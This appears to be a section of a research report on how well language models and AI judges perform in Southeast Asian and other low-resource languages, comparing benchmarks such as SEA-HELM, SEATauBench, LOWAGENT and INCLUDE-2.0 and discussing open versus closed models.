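A Pearson correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, which measure how widely each set is spread. If a judge gives every dialogue a 3, as M-Prometheus did in Indonesian, its standard deviation is zero and the correlation is undefined. If a judge gives nearly every dialogue a 3, the correlation can be calculated but depends on a handful of exceptions. People also gave high grades to almost every Indonesian dialogue, which left little variation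 for the judge to match, so the low correlation is weak evidence that it judged badly.

In Javanese, the correlation looks fairly high mainly because both the judge and the people scored Llama low. The judge's and the people's average scores for the four models have a correlation of about 0.6, even though the judge's average for one model is completely wrong. A correlation also doesn't change with an error that applies equally to all texts, so the judge could add half a point to every Thai dialogue and its correlation would still be 0.66.

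Simple agreement percentages have a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 mini agreed with human graders on whether the speakers matched their descriptions in 94.5% of Minangkabau dialogues but only 42% of Indonesian ones. It answered yes for nearly every dialogue in both languages. The Indonesian graders often answered no, but the Minangkabau graders usually answered yes, so a judge that always answered yes would have agreed with them at least as often as GPT-4.1 mini did.

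### Evidence from other judges

Sinanta and colleagues avoid some of these problems by reporting the size and direction of the judge's errors as well as a correlation. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated fluency from 1 to 5, and they compared its scores with the average of two human annotators' scores. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings.

| Language | Correlation, judge with people | Correlation, one annotator with the other | Judge's average error | Judge's average bias |
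|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Vietnamese | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.44 | +0.40 |
| Javanese | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.87 | +0.44 |
| Minangkabau | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.91 | +0.60 |
| Acehnese | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.86 | +0.58 |
| Hitu | 0.15 | 0.49 | 1.70 | +1.19 |

The judge overrated every language except Indonesian, and it overrated Hitu most. This makes the gaps between languages look smaller than they are. The gap between Indonesian and Hitu, for example, looks about 1.2 points smaller on a five-point scale.

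The correlation in Acehnese is high partly because the three models differed so much that their texts were easy to rank. Even so, the judge's scores were more than half a point too high on average. In Javanese, the judge agreed with people about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other, so the low figure may be due as much to the annotators as to the judge. The judge failed most clearly in Hitu, where the annotators agreed moderately well on which texts were better, but the judge's ranking was only weakly related to theirs. The obvious explanation is the judge's lack of knowledge of Hitu.

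*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested whether five models, used as judges, gave the same verdict on the same content in 25 languages. Each model was shown the official correct answer to a question, or a reference translation or summary, and asked whether it was correct. A perfect judge would say yes every time. Consistency across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was particularly poor in low-resource languages.

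Kappa exaggerates the problem in some cases, for the same reason that correlations do. On one set of questions about short passages, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers but had a kappa of only 0.14. At that acceptance rate, chance alone would produce 95% agreement between any two languages. A kappa of 0.14 corresponds to about 96% agreement, which is quite consistent for someone using the judge. Llama 3.3, however, did fail at judging translations. It accepted only 54% of the reference translations, and its verdicts in two languages matched about 58% of the time, little better than chance.

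An AI judge can also be consistent across languages but often wrong. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured consistency and accuracy on six sets of questions, and the judge was most consistent on a set where it was right only 56% of the time.

Newer and larger models are much more consistent across languages when the task is to spot a factual mistake. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models by giving them an image, a question and two answers, and asking which answer was better. GPT-5 chose correctly 81.7% of the time in English and 81.0% in Indonesian, and it stayed between 80.6% and 82.5% in all 25 languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 56%, but it did no better in English, so it was a weak judge in general. A translation model had produced both answers in every language except English, and the judges were told to look for correctness, detail, clarity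 and invented claims. GPT-5's result therefore shows that it understands Indonesian well enough to compare two answers, but not that it can recognise bad Indonesian. The test did not include Javanese, Thai or Tagalog.

*The Invisible Gap* casts doubt on whether newer AI judges have learned to recognise bad writing. Native speakers gave 72 answers scores out of 12, and a language model's scores differed from theirs by about 4 points on average. The model gave one answer 10.4, while the native speaker gave it 3. The native speakers complained most often about register, describing Gemini's answers to casual requests as too formal.

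### What translated tests leave out

Researchers usually make a translated test by translating English multiple-choice questions and their options, then count how often a model picks the right letter. This scoring needs no human grader or AI judge. Because the content is the same in every language, a lower score in Thai than in English seems to measure the effect of the language alone.

A model answers a multiple-choice question by picking an option, so it can get full marks without writing a sentence of Thai, and models often understand a language better than they write it. With four options, guessing would also get about a quarter of the questions right. A small gap on such a test is good evidence that a model understands the language, but almost no evidence that it can write the letters and explanations people ask for well enough for them to use.

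A translated test also reflects the interests of the people who wrote the original questions. Al Kautsar and colleagues cite translated dialogue data in which a user in Dubai is sent to places in Cambridge. Swapping in local names doesn't fully solve this. In the study by Pranida and colleagues, the corrected translations still had low cultural scores.

A model can also lose points because a mistranslated question has no right answer, which presumably happens more often in languages that translation systems handle badly. Translation errors therefore tend to exaggerate the gap, while the lack of any writing in the test tends to hide it, and the score alone doesn't show which effect is larger.

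Developers can filter out some translation mistakes. Laskar and colleagues scored each translated item with two automatic measures of quality. If an item scored below 0.75, a person checked it by translating it back into English. They redid bad translations and removed items that still scored too low. This process catches changes of meaning, but not faults such as a missing *po* in Tagalog.

Some tests use both translated questions and an AI judge. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023), whose work is covered in the *Challenges and Recommendations* survey, translated an English chat test into Arabic and had GPT-4 score the answers. They relied on evidence that GPT-4 agreed with people about 85% of the time in English, but no one compared its Arabic scores with human ones.

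### When an AI judge is worth using

The practical case for AI judges is strong. The dialogues that Al Kautsar and colleagues generated contain nearly ten million words, and grading them all by hand would require three people to read every one. Sinanta and colleagues collected human ratings for only 4,860 of their 54,000 texts, most of which were single sentences. Finding even two qualified raters is difficult for a language as small as Hitu, and without AI judges many languages would have no scores.

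An AI judge that scores too generously can still find bad text. GPT-4.1 mini gave Aya's Tagalog 1.45 for fluency and Llama's 2.31. In the four languages with human grades, it hardly ever scored a model lower than people did, so Aya's Tagalog was probably poor. The 3.00 it gave Gemini and GPT-4o mini for Tagalog is much less informative, because it gave Aya's Javanese the same score.

Anyone who wants to rely on an AI judge's high scores needs a sample of human ratings in the same language, which is often missing. In the *Challenges and Recommendations* survey, 23 of the 33 papers compared their judge with people or with known correct labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English, where a check is least needed. Eight made no such comparison, including three that judged low-resource languages.

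The sample does not need to be large. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), three native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, rated 100 texts for grammar, coherence and correct language. Their agreement was between 0.69 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect, which is high enough to test a judge against. Researchers should report the agreement between human raters alongside the judge's results, average error and bias. The sample should also include some bad text, because a judge that always gives full marks will pass if every answer is good.

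Tests need a separate check for answers in the wrong language. A test of factual knowledge can reasonably ignore the language of an answer, and *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) instructs its judge to do so in the rubric. The paper notes that the language then needs a separate label. A simple way to test a judge of Javanese would be to mix twenty well-written Indonesian dialogues in with the Javanese ones and see what scores they get.

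The survey recommends pairing the AI judge with an automatic score based on shared wording, partly to catch answers in the wrong variety of a language. The score can catch these only if the varieties differ enough in vocabulary, and Southern and Central Thai do not.

Adding more judges helps only somewhat. Fu and Liu took a majority vote of three open-weight models, and its verdicts were usually more consistent than those of the least consistent model. But on two of the five yes-or-no tasks the best single model was more consistent than the vote, and on a third all three models were. A vote also can't correct a mistake that all the judges make, and all three judges in the Southeast Asian study rated Aya's Javanese as fluent.

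AI judges are more dependable for comparing models than for grading single answers. Watts and colleagues (2024), also in the survey, compared GPT-4's judgments with those of people in ten Indian languages. Agreement had a kappa of 0.49 when both chose the better of two answers, and 0.31 when they scored answers one at a time. Their paired choices produced fairly similar rankings of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A developer choosing between two models for Javanese could reasonably start with such a ranking, then pay a few Javanese speakers to read the top model's answers.

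## How do open and closed models compare now?

In tests published in 2026, the best closed models usually beat open-weight ones. Much of this lead also appears in English, so it is mostly a difference in general ability. Open-weight models fall further behind mainly in languages with very little text. Javanese is probably one of these, but none of the tests in this section includes it.

### SEA-HELM

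A developer who wants a ranking of models for Southeast Asian languages would probably start with SEA-HELM, a collection of tests with a public leaderboard. AI Singapore, a state-funded research programme, runs it. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) divides the tests into five "pillars". One covers long-standing language tasks, such as translating, summarising and answering questions about a passage. Another covers following instructions and chatting. The other three cover grammar and implied meaning, local culture, and recognising abusive language. In the 2025 version, no language had tests in all five. Thai had none for grammar or culture, Indonesian had none for culture, and Filipino had none for grammar.

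Models receive each prompt in the language being tested and must put their answer after a set word, such as *Jawaban* ("answer") in Indonesian. They get no credit if they omit the word. Susanto and colleagues then rescale each score so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100. On a test with four options, 25% right becomes 0 and 70% right becomes 60. They average the rescaled scores within each skill, then across skills for each language, and then across languages for a regional score.

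In the instruction-following test, Susanto and colleagues penalize answers in the wrong language by multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of its answers in the right language. A model that follows 80% of the instructions but answers in Thai only half the time, when tested in Thai, scores 40%.

In the chat test, an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. In 2025 the judge was a version of GPT-4 and the opponent was GPT-3.5. According to the documentation for AI Singapore's May 2026 model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, gpt-oss-120b is now both judge and opponent. Chat scores from before and after the change are therefore not comparable, and the new judge may favour its own answers. Most of the other tests have a model choose an option or extract a short answer, so a high total score is weak evidence that a model writes well.

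The changelog of AI Singapore's *SEA-HELM* code repository shows that by January 2026 the suite also covered Malay, Burmese, Lao and Khmer, and that each model's score was an average of eight runs. Javanese was not on the list. AI Singapore tuned its May model on seven regional languages, including Indonesian, Thai and Filipino but not Javanese. The model's documentation gives no scores by language and refers readers to the leaderboard.

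In April 2026, a developer copied the leaderboard's totals for open-weight models into a personal code repository, *gemma4 SEA* (2026). The table shows some of these totals.

| Open-weight model | Parameters | SEA-HELM total |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4 (based on Qwen) | 32 billion | 60.8 |
| Qwen 3 Next | 80 billion | 60.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 59.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 53.3 |
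| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 49.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 33.0 |

The model in first place comes from AI Singapore, which also runs the leaderboard, but its 0.1-point lead is too small to mean much. Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote poor Javanese in *SEADialogues*, scores far below the leaders, so its results are weak evidence of what open-weight models can do in 2026.

The repository has few scores for single languages. Gemma 3 27B scored 64.1 in Indonesian and 67.7 in Filipino, but the tests differ, so this doesn't show that its Filipino is better. The developer also ran the newer Gemma 4 31B, but only on the knowledge questions. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it scored 85% in both Indonesian and Filipino and 77% in Thai. The Thai questions came from national exams and the Indonesian and Filipino ones from a translated English test, so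 the lower score doesn't show that the model is weaker in Thai.

The copied tables contain no English scores and no closed models. Older SEA-HELM results do compare open and closed models directly. In early 2025, Susanto and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, did about as well overall as GPT-4o.

### Dialogue games in 30 languages

The broadest comparison from 2026 includes no Southeast Asian languages, but it tests whether models can use a language over many turns. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 games in the 24 official languages of the European Union and in Arabic, Chinese, Russian, Serbian, Turkish and Ukrainian. In one game, a player describes a word without using a list of forbidden words. In others, players negotiate over how to split a set of items, or one player tells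 another how to redraw a picture made of squares. Copies of the same model play with each other, and a program, rather than an AI judge, checks every move against the rules and decides whether they have succeeded.

GPT-5.2 translated the instructions and the rules for reading players' moves, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked the translations. Native speakers then checked the translations in six of the languages. Each model played 400 games per language, or 380 in Chinese, where the researchers left out a game based on five-letter words.

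A model's score is the percentage of games it finishes without breaking the rules, multiplied by its average success in those games. In English, GPT-5.4 finished 98.1% of its games with an average success of 93.6 out of 100, which gives a score of 91.8. The table also shows the average cost of playing all the games in one language, at list prices from July 2026.

| Model | English | Average of 30 languages | Irish | Maltese | Cost per language |
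|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 91.8 | 88.8 | 84.9 | 92.0 | $32.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 84.4 | 78.9 | 76.3 | 75.6 | $41.60 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 40.5 | 45.4 | $8.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 58.5 | 37.8 | 64.3 | $3.68 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 68.2 | 53.0 | 30.4 | 32.7 | $4.37 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50.6 | 50.3 | 16.9 | 34.2 | $0.60 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 46.9 | 32.4 | 40.1 | $2.72 |
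| Mistral-Large-3 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 19.3 | 12.3 | $2.10 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 21.4 | 16.0 | 6.9 | 2.3 | $2.08 |

Both closed models beat every open-weight model in all 30 languages tested, including the 24 official EU languages. In the EU languages, the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and the best open-weight model ranged from 5.6 points in Greek to 35.8 in Irish.

GPT-5.4 led GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model overall, by 26.2 points in English and by the same margin on average across all 30 languages. GLM-5.2 also scored higher in nine other languages than in English. In most of Europe's languages, then, it trails mainly because it is worse at the games, not because it handles languages other than English badly. The exceptions are Irish and Maltese, where GPT-5.4's lead grew to about 45 points. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did almost as well in Maltese as in English, but its score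 in Irish was more than 40% lower.

The amount of web text in a language was a good predictor of how well the open-weight models did in it, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but for the two closed models the correlation was close to zero. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that a model can do nearly as well in a small language as in English, but that public web text alone isn't enough. The closed models could have had better private data, had more training on tasks in many languages, or been better at learning from little text. The results alone don't show which of these explains the difference.

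If the same pattern holds in Southeast Asia, the best open-weight models should be nearly as good in Indonesian and Thai as in English. The amount of Thai in *FineWeb2* is in the same range as the amount of Latvian or Slovenian, and GLM-5.2 kept over 90% of its English score in both. Javanese has so little text that it is closer to Irish and Maltese. This is only a guess from the amount of text, and Javanese also lacks the supply of translated laws and documents that Irish and Maltese have as official EU languages.

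Small differences between languages in this study aren't reliable, because each model played only one round in each language and some low scores may come from faulty rules for reading the players' moves. GPT-5.4's lowest score in an EU language was 74.1 in Romanian, although Romanian isn't an obscure language. It finished only 82% of its Romanian games, but in those it did almost as well as in English. Hakimov and colleagues blame the move-reading rules for the failures in a few combinations of game and language that almost no model could finish.

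Using a language other than English usually costs more too. Across all nine models, the median language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower. In Irish, the median model cost 2.2 times as much as in English and scored 58% as high. Part of the extra cost arises because model owners charge by the token, and tokenisers split a typical English word into about 1.4 tokens but a Maltese word into about 3. Low costs can also reflect failed games, which end early.

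The closed models get better results but cost much more. In Maltese, GPT-5.4 cost $33 and scored 92.0, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $5 and scored 64.3.

### Customer service in Thai, Indonesian and Filipino

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by operating software. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. One model plays the customer. The agent has to work out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules, and use software tools to look up and change records. A trial succeeds only if it ends in the expected state, for example with the right order cancelled.

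The researchers translated the test one part at a time, which helps show where language causes trouble. The three agents succeeded in an average of 62% of trials when everything was in English, and 61% when only the conversation was in another language. When the rules, records and tool descriptions were in that language too, the average fell to 51%. The rate was 45% in Thai, 51% in both Indonesian and Filipino, 52% in Vietnamese and 58% in Chinese.

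So the agents coped well with a Thai-speaking customer as long as the company's own material stayed in English. Their most common mistakes were leaving out a required action, breaking a company rule and misunderstanding the task. They made far fewer mistakes when filling in the tools' fields. Whether an agent kept to the right language had almost no relation to how reliably it succeeded. These failures differ from the broken Javanese of 2024, because an agent can write acceptable Thai and still cancel the wrong order.

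Agents were also less reliable when they had to repeat a task, especially in Thai. Nguyen and colleagues ran each task three times and divided the rate of succeeding all three times by the single-trial success rate. The ratio was 0.66 in English and 0.55 in fully Thai tasks. Multiplying these ratios by the single-trial success rates suggests that agents succeeded all three times on about 41% of tasks in English and 25% in Thai.

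The best agent was the open-weight Kimi-K2.5, which succeeded in 75% of the English trials, compared with 66% for the closed GPT-5-mini and 45% for the open-weight Qwen3-235B. Kimi-K2.5 also had the highest average when everything was in the local language, at 61%, although GPT-5-mini narrowly beat it on the shop's tasks. Companies in Southeast Asia therefore can't assume that a closed model will be better than an open-weight one. But GPT-5-mini is a smaller, cheaper version of GPT-5, so this result doesn't show that open-weight models have caught up with the best closed ones.

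The agents did as well in Filipino as in Indonesian, although *FineWeb2* has more than 40 times as much Indonesian text. Perhaps they only needed to understand Filipino well enough to apply the rules, which takes less training text than writing it well. Many everyday Filipino texts also contain English words, which may make them easier for a model trained mainly on English.

Some of the drop from English may come from the test rather than the agents. Qwen3-235B played the customer, and an AI judge found that it made serious mistakes in 21% of English simulations and in 23% to 31% of those fully in another language. The experiments also used translations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, without the 2,894 corrections added later. Native speakers found translation errors that changed the correct action in only two of 254 Indonesian items and in none of the 200 Thai or 183 Filipino items, so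 translation errors are unlikely to explain most of the drop.

A model's English results are still useful for choosing an agent. Models that succeeded more often at a type of task in English generally did so in the other languages too, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. English results were much worse at predicting how consistently an agent would succeed in Thai, with a correlation of 0.49. These figures come from only three models and three types of company.

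### Using websites in other languages

*LOWAGENT* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six purpose-built websites, including a shop, a railway ticket office and a government portal. Each site's code and tasks are the same in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. The researchers used an AI model to help with translation, and native speakers checked the results. In one example, an agent had to buy an item below a certain price. When asked in English, it set the price filter and chose correctly. When asked in Bengali, it found the right kind of product but skipped the filter and chose one that was too expensive.

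The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. The last column shows how many percentage points lower each model scored, on average, in the other four languages than in English.

| Model | English | Hindi | Amharic | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (closed) | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 85.3 | 78.7 | 68.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | 83.6 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 12.6 |
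| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2 | 53.8 | 30.9 | 18.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9 | 40.7 | 34.2 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.1 | 36.4 | 29.3 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9 | 29.3 | 6.4 | 18.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

On average, the closed models completed 85% of the tasks in English and 9 percentage points fewer in the other languages. The open-weight models completed 43% in English and 13 points fewer in the other languages. These drops are about 10% of the English score for the closed models and 30% for the open-weight ones. Gemma 3 4B had the smallest drop of any model, but only because it completed so few tasks in English that its score could not drop far.

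A newer closed model is not always better in these languages. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu, and about the same in Amharic. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite beat both in every language.

None of these languages is Southeast Asian, and the open-weight models have at most 27 billion parameters. Two of the families, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, are also older than the closed models. The study is good evidence about small models that someone might run on their own computer, but not about the largest open-weight models of 2026.

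### Is the difference due to size?

If open-weight models do badly, an obvious possible cause is their size, because researchers often test small ones that are cheap to run. The cause can't be openness itself, since releasing a model's parameters doesn't make its Thai worse.

The effect of size is clearest among models from the same family. On SEA-HELM, Llama 3.1 scores 33.0 with 8 billion parameters and 49.6 with 70 billion, and Gemma 3 scores 42.8 with 4 billion and 59.7 with 27 billion. But larger models are also better at English, so size doesn't necessarily reduce the gap between languages. In the website tests, Gemma 3 12B scored 27% lower in the other languages than in English, and the drop for Gemma 3 27B was only slightly smaller, at 24%.

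Size is a poor guide to performance when comparing models from different families. Gemma 3 12B scores higher on SEA-HELM than Llama 3.3 70B. In the dialogue games, Mistral-Large-3 has 675 billion parameters but scored lower on average than Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.6-35B, and its score in Maltese was less than a quarter of its score in English. Training must account for much of the difference between these models.

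Large open-weight models seem to match closed ones in some work with major languages. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested 12 models from 2025 on long United Nations reports in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The large open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones in the languages with more text, and one of them, GLM-4.5, wrote the best summaries. The closed models did clearly better in the languages with less text, especially compared with the smaller open-weight models.

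This partly matches the results from the dialogue games, where open-weight models also had the most trouble in languages with little available text. The results differ for major languages, in which closed models easily outperformed open-weight ones in the games. This may be because the games need more planning and stricter attention to rules than summarising a report. Hakimov and colleagues also tested newer models, and the closed ones may have pulled ahead by then.

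The sizes of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 are not public, so it is unknown how much of their lead comes from size. Someone choosing a model may only need to know that open-weight models vary widely. Kimi-K2.5 beat a closed model at customer service, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 6% of the Amharic website tasks.

### Is English near its ceiling?

On some tests, models have little room left to improve in English, so other languages can only catch up. GPT-5.4 scored 91.8 in the English dialogue games and slightly higher in eight other languages, including Finnish and Maltese. When scores are this close to full marks, a test can't show much difference between languages, even if one exists.

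Tests of understanding can also show little or no gap between languages. *SEA-NLI* (2026) tests whether models can tell if one statement follows from another, using material about Southeast Asian cultures. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored slightly higher overall in the regional languages than in English (about 90 versus 89 for GPT-5.4). Both of GPT-5.4's scores leave some room for improvement, but the language of the question no longer seems to limit these models.

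English scores are much further from perfect when a model has to complete a long task. Even Kimi-K2.5 failed a quarter of the English customer service trials, and the closed models failed about one in seven of the English website tasks. In these tests, the models were even less reliable in other languages.

Models are harder to compare on writing because few tests measure it well. On the FilBench leaderboard for Philippine languages, GPT-4o scored 89 on long-standing language tasks and 80 on reading comprehension, but only 55 on producing text. That model dates from 2024, and the three scores don't share a scale, so stricter scoring may explain part of the drop. In the newer tests on United Nations reports, models were good at finding particular facts and much worse at filling in a missing paragraph. Li and colleagues found that the models' paragraphs often read smoothly but contained claims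 that the report didn't support, which a fluency score would miss in English as easily as in Thai.

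## Is the weakness in the language or in local knowledge?

If a chatbot wrongly answers an Indonesian question about a wedding custom, the cause may be weak Indonesian or a missing fact. More practice in Indonesian would help only with the first problem. *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (2023) tested early chatbots on questions from Indonesian schools, which teach and examine Minangkabau culture in Indonesian. The chatbots did reasonably well on the Indonesian language but poorly on Minangkabau culture, so their mistakes about the culture probably came from missing knowledge rather than weak Indonesian.

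### Exam questions from 86 countries

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of this kind in *INCLUDE-2.0*. With the help of native speakers, they collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from school and university exams, professional certificates and licence tests. About 78% of the questions had not appeared in public test collections, so models are less likely to have memorised the answers. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English, and each model answered both versions.

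GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions into four types by how the answer depends on a place. The examples below do not come from the test.

| Type | What it covers | Southeast Asian example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | The answer is the same everywhere | A Thai pupil has to work out the area of a triangle |
| Region-conditional | The answer depends on the country | The voting age, which is 17 in Indonesia and 18 in Thailand and the Philippines |
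| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about a place that major English sources document | The name of Indonesia's first president |
| Region-embedded | A fixed fact recorded mainly in the community's own language or in local sources | The cloth that a woman in North Sumatra would buy for her daughter-in-law |

The last example adapts a question from *No Shortcuts to Culture* (Permadi, Tan and colleagues, 2026). The answer is *ulos*, a woven cloth. English tourist guides also mention ulos, so someone else might call the question region-anchored. Two people labelled 100 of the test's questions without seeing GPT-5.5's labels. They agreed with each other on 76%, and GPT-5.5's labels matched theirs on about 80%.

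The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the original language and then in English, averaged across all languages. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | All questions | Region-agnostic | Region-anchored | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (closed) | 79.7 / 71.2 | 81.1 / 75.5 | 86.4 / 81.7 | 75.2 / 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 77.5 / 71.3 | 78.7 / 76.0 | 86.1 / 82.5 | 72.5 / 63.4 |
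| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 74.5 / 70.2 | 77.0 / 76.0 | 83.3 / 82.2 | 67.0 / 60.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 70.1 / 66.8 | 72.1 / 73.2 | 79.4 / 80.4 | 62.5 / 55.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.3 / 64.7 | 70.9 / 72.1 | 80.0 / 77.9 | 57.0 / 51.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 58.6 / 62.0 | 64.3 / 71.6 | 62.7 / 72.6 | 43.1 / 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.5 / 59.2 | 56.7 / 66.8 | 65.4 / 73.0 | 45.3 / 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 / 47.0 | 37.5 / 53.8 | 38.4 / 57.6 | 29.5 / 35.4 |

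All four closed models did better in the original language than in English. Every open-weight model except Gemma 4 31B did better in English. Translation into English raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 12 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by more than 8.

Every model also scored lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. In the original language, the average drop was 14.5 points for the closed models and 14.4 for the open-weight ones. Some of this drop follows from the definition, because a question counts as region-embedded only if the answer seems hard to find in English sources, and these models were trained largely on English text. GPT-5.5 might also have labeled a fact as obscure because it lacked that knowledge, which would make the drop look larger than it is. But the human labels mostly matched GPT-5.5's, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

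### Right in one language and wrong in the other

Averages can't show whether a model missed the same questions in both languages. Romanou and colleagues therefore sorted the questions by whether the model answered correctly in both languages, only in English, only in the original language, or in neither. As in the earlier example of the Thai tax rule, a model that is right only in English has trouble with the original language, and one that is wrong in both most likely lacks the fact. A model that is right only in the original language probably learned the fact from local text, unless the translation distorted the question.

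The next table gives these outcomes for all questions except the region-agnostic ones. The paper reports the one-language shares and the overall accuracy, and the other two columns follow by subtraction. The bottom row shows what random guessing would produce.

| Model | Right in both | Original only | English only | Wrong in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65% | 14% | 4% | 17% |
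| GPT-5.5 | 65% | 12% | 4% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 12% | 8% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 13% | 15% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 13% | 24% | 43% |
| Guessing | 6% | 19% | 19% | 56% |

Gemini got 4% of these questions right only in English and 17% wrong in both languages. For the best models, then, missing knowledge is a bigger problem than the language of the question. Llama 3.1 8B got 24% right only in English, but lucky guesses account for part of the share that any model gets right in only one language, especially a model this weak.

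When a model answers a question correctly only in English, the cause could still be that local facts are particularly hard for it to retrieve in the local language. As a control, Romanou and colleagues used region-agnostic questions, such as ones about triangles, which require the same reading but no local knowledge. Of the regional questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right in English, it missed 57.5% in the original language. For region-agnostic questions, the figure was 54.2%. These rates are close, so the model's problem was mainly the language. No model's two rates differed by more than 5.8 percentage points.

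Some facts seem to be missing from every model. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group scored no better than chance in both languages. Of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions, 13.6% were knowledge-dark, but the share was 34% for those from Ghana and 30% for those from Nigeria. The paper lists 18 countries with high shares, and none is in Southeast Asia.

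### Did the translations make English look worse?

GPT-5.5 made all the English translations, and people did not fully check them. Any mistranslated questions would lower a model's English score and make it look better in the original language by comparison.

The region-agnostic scores suggest that this happened. A geometry question should not be harder for Gemini 3.5 Flash in English than in Telugu, yet the model scored 5.6 points lower in English on the region-agnostic questions. The largest subject in the test is language and linguistics, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Indonesian spelling may make no sense in English.

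Subtracting the difference on region-agnostic questions gives a rough correction. On region-embedded questions, Gemini scored 11.9 points higher in the original language than in English, or 6.3 points higher after the correction. For the four closed models, the corrected advantage is between 5 and 8 points. Even these figures may be too high, because the name of a ritual is harder to translate than a geometry problem.

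An older test, *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), also found an advantage for the local language. Native speakers of 31 languages wrote questions about locally relevant topics from Wikipedia, and human translators put them into English. GPT-4o scored 3.1 points higher in the original language, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 6.1 points higher. Hupkes and Bogoychev also found that machine translation lowered every model's average score by 2% to 34% compared with human translation. The advantage of asking in the local language is therefore probably real, but smaller than the raw scores in *INCLUDE-2.0* suggest.

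### Do larger models have a smaller language gap?

Romanou and colleagues also tested whether the gap between English and the original language shrinks as open-weight models get larger. They used only region-agnostic questions, so that missing local knowledge would not affect the result. They used a regression to estimate how the chance of a correct answer depended on model size, question language, and the interaction between them. Larger models were more accurate. The regression estimate suggested that the gap narrows slightly with size, but the plausible values ranged from a widening gap to a clear narrowing.

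Within model families, the gap was mostly smaller in larger models. It fell from 16.3 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 10.1 with 70 billion, and from 9.2 to 4.0 between the smallest and largest versions of Gemma 3. But it was 9.2 points for both sizes of Apertus, a Swiss model. The family also mattered at least as much as the size, since Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters had a smaller gap than the largest Llama.

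### Results for the four languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* provides little evidence on most of the languages compared here. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model, correctly answered 87.2% of the 11,045 Indonesian questions, above its average of 79.7%. However, the exams differ in subject and difficulty, and Romanou and colleagues warn against comparing countries. Tagalog has only 492 questions, and the paper does not report its scores separately. Thai and Javanese are not included.

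*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge, covers all four. Over 350 researchers from more than 65 countries built it. Its latest version includes results for models from 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One part has 103 questions, translated from English and corrected by native speakers, on topics such as the properties of objects. For the other part, native speakers wrote 100 questions directly in each language, many about local food and customs. The table gives the score of whichever model did best.

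| Language | Translated questions | Questions written in the language | Share of the latter about local culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Javanese | 98% | 93% | 62% |
| Tagalog | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Thai | 99% | 99% | 49% |
| English | 100% | 96% | 13% |

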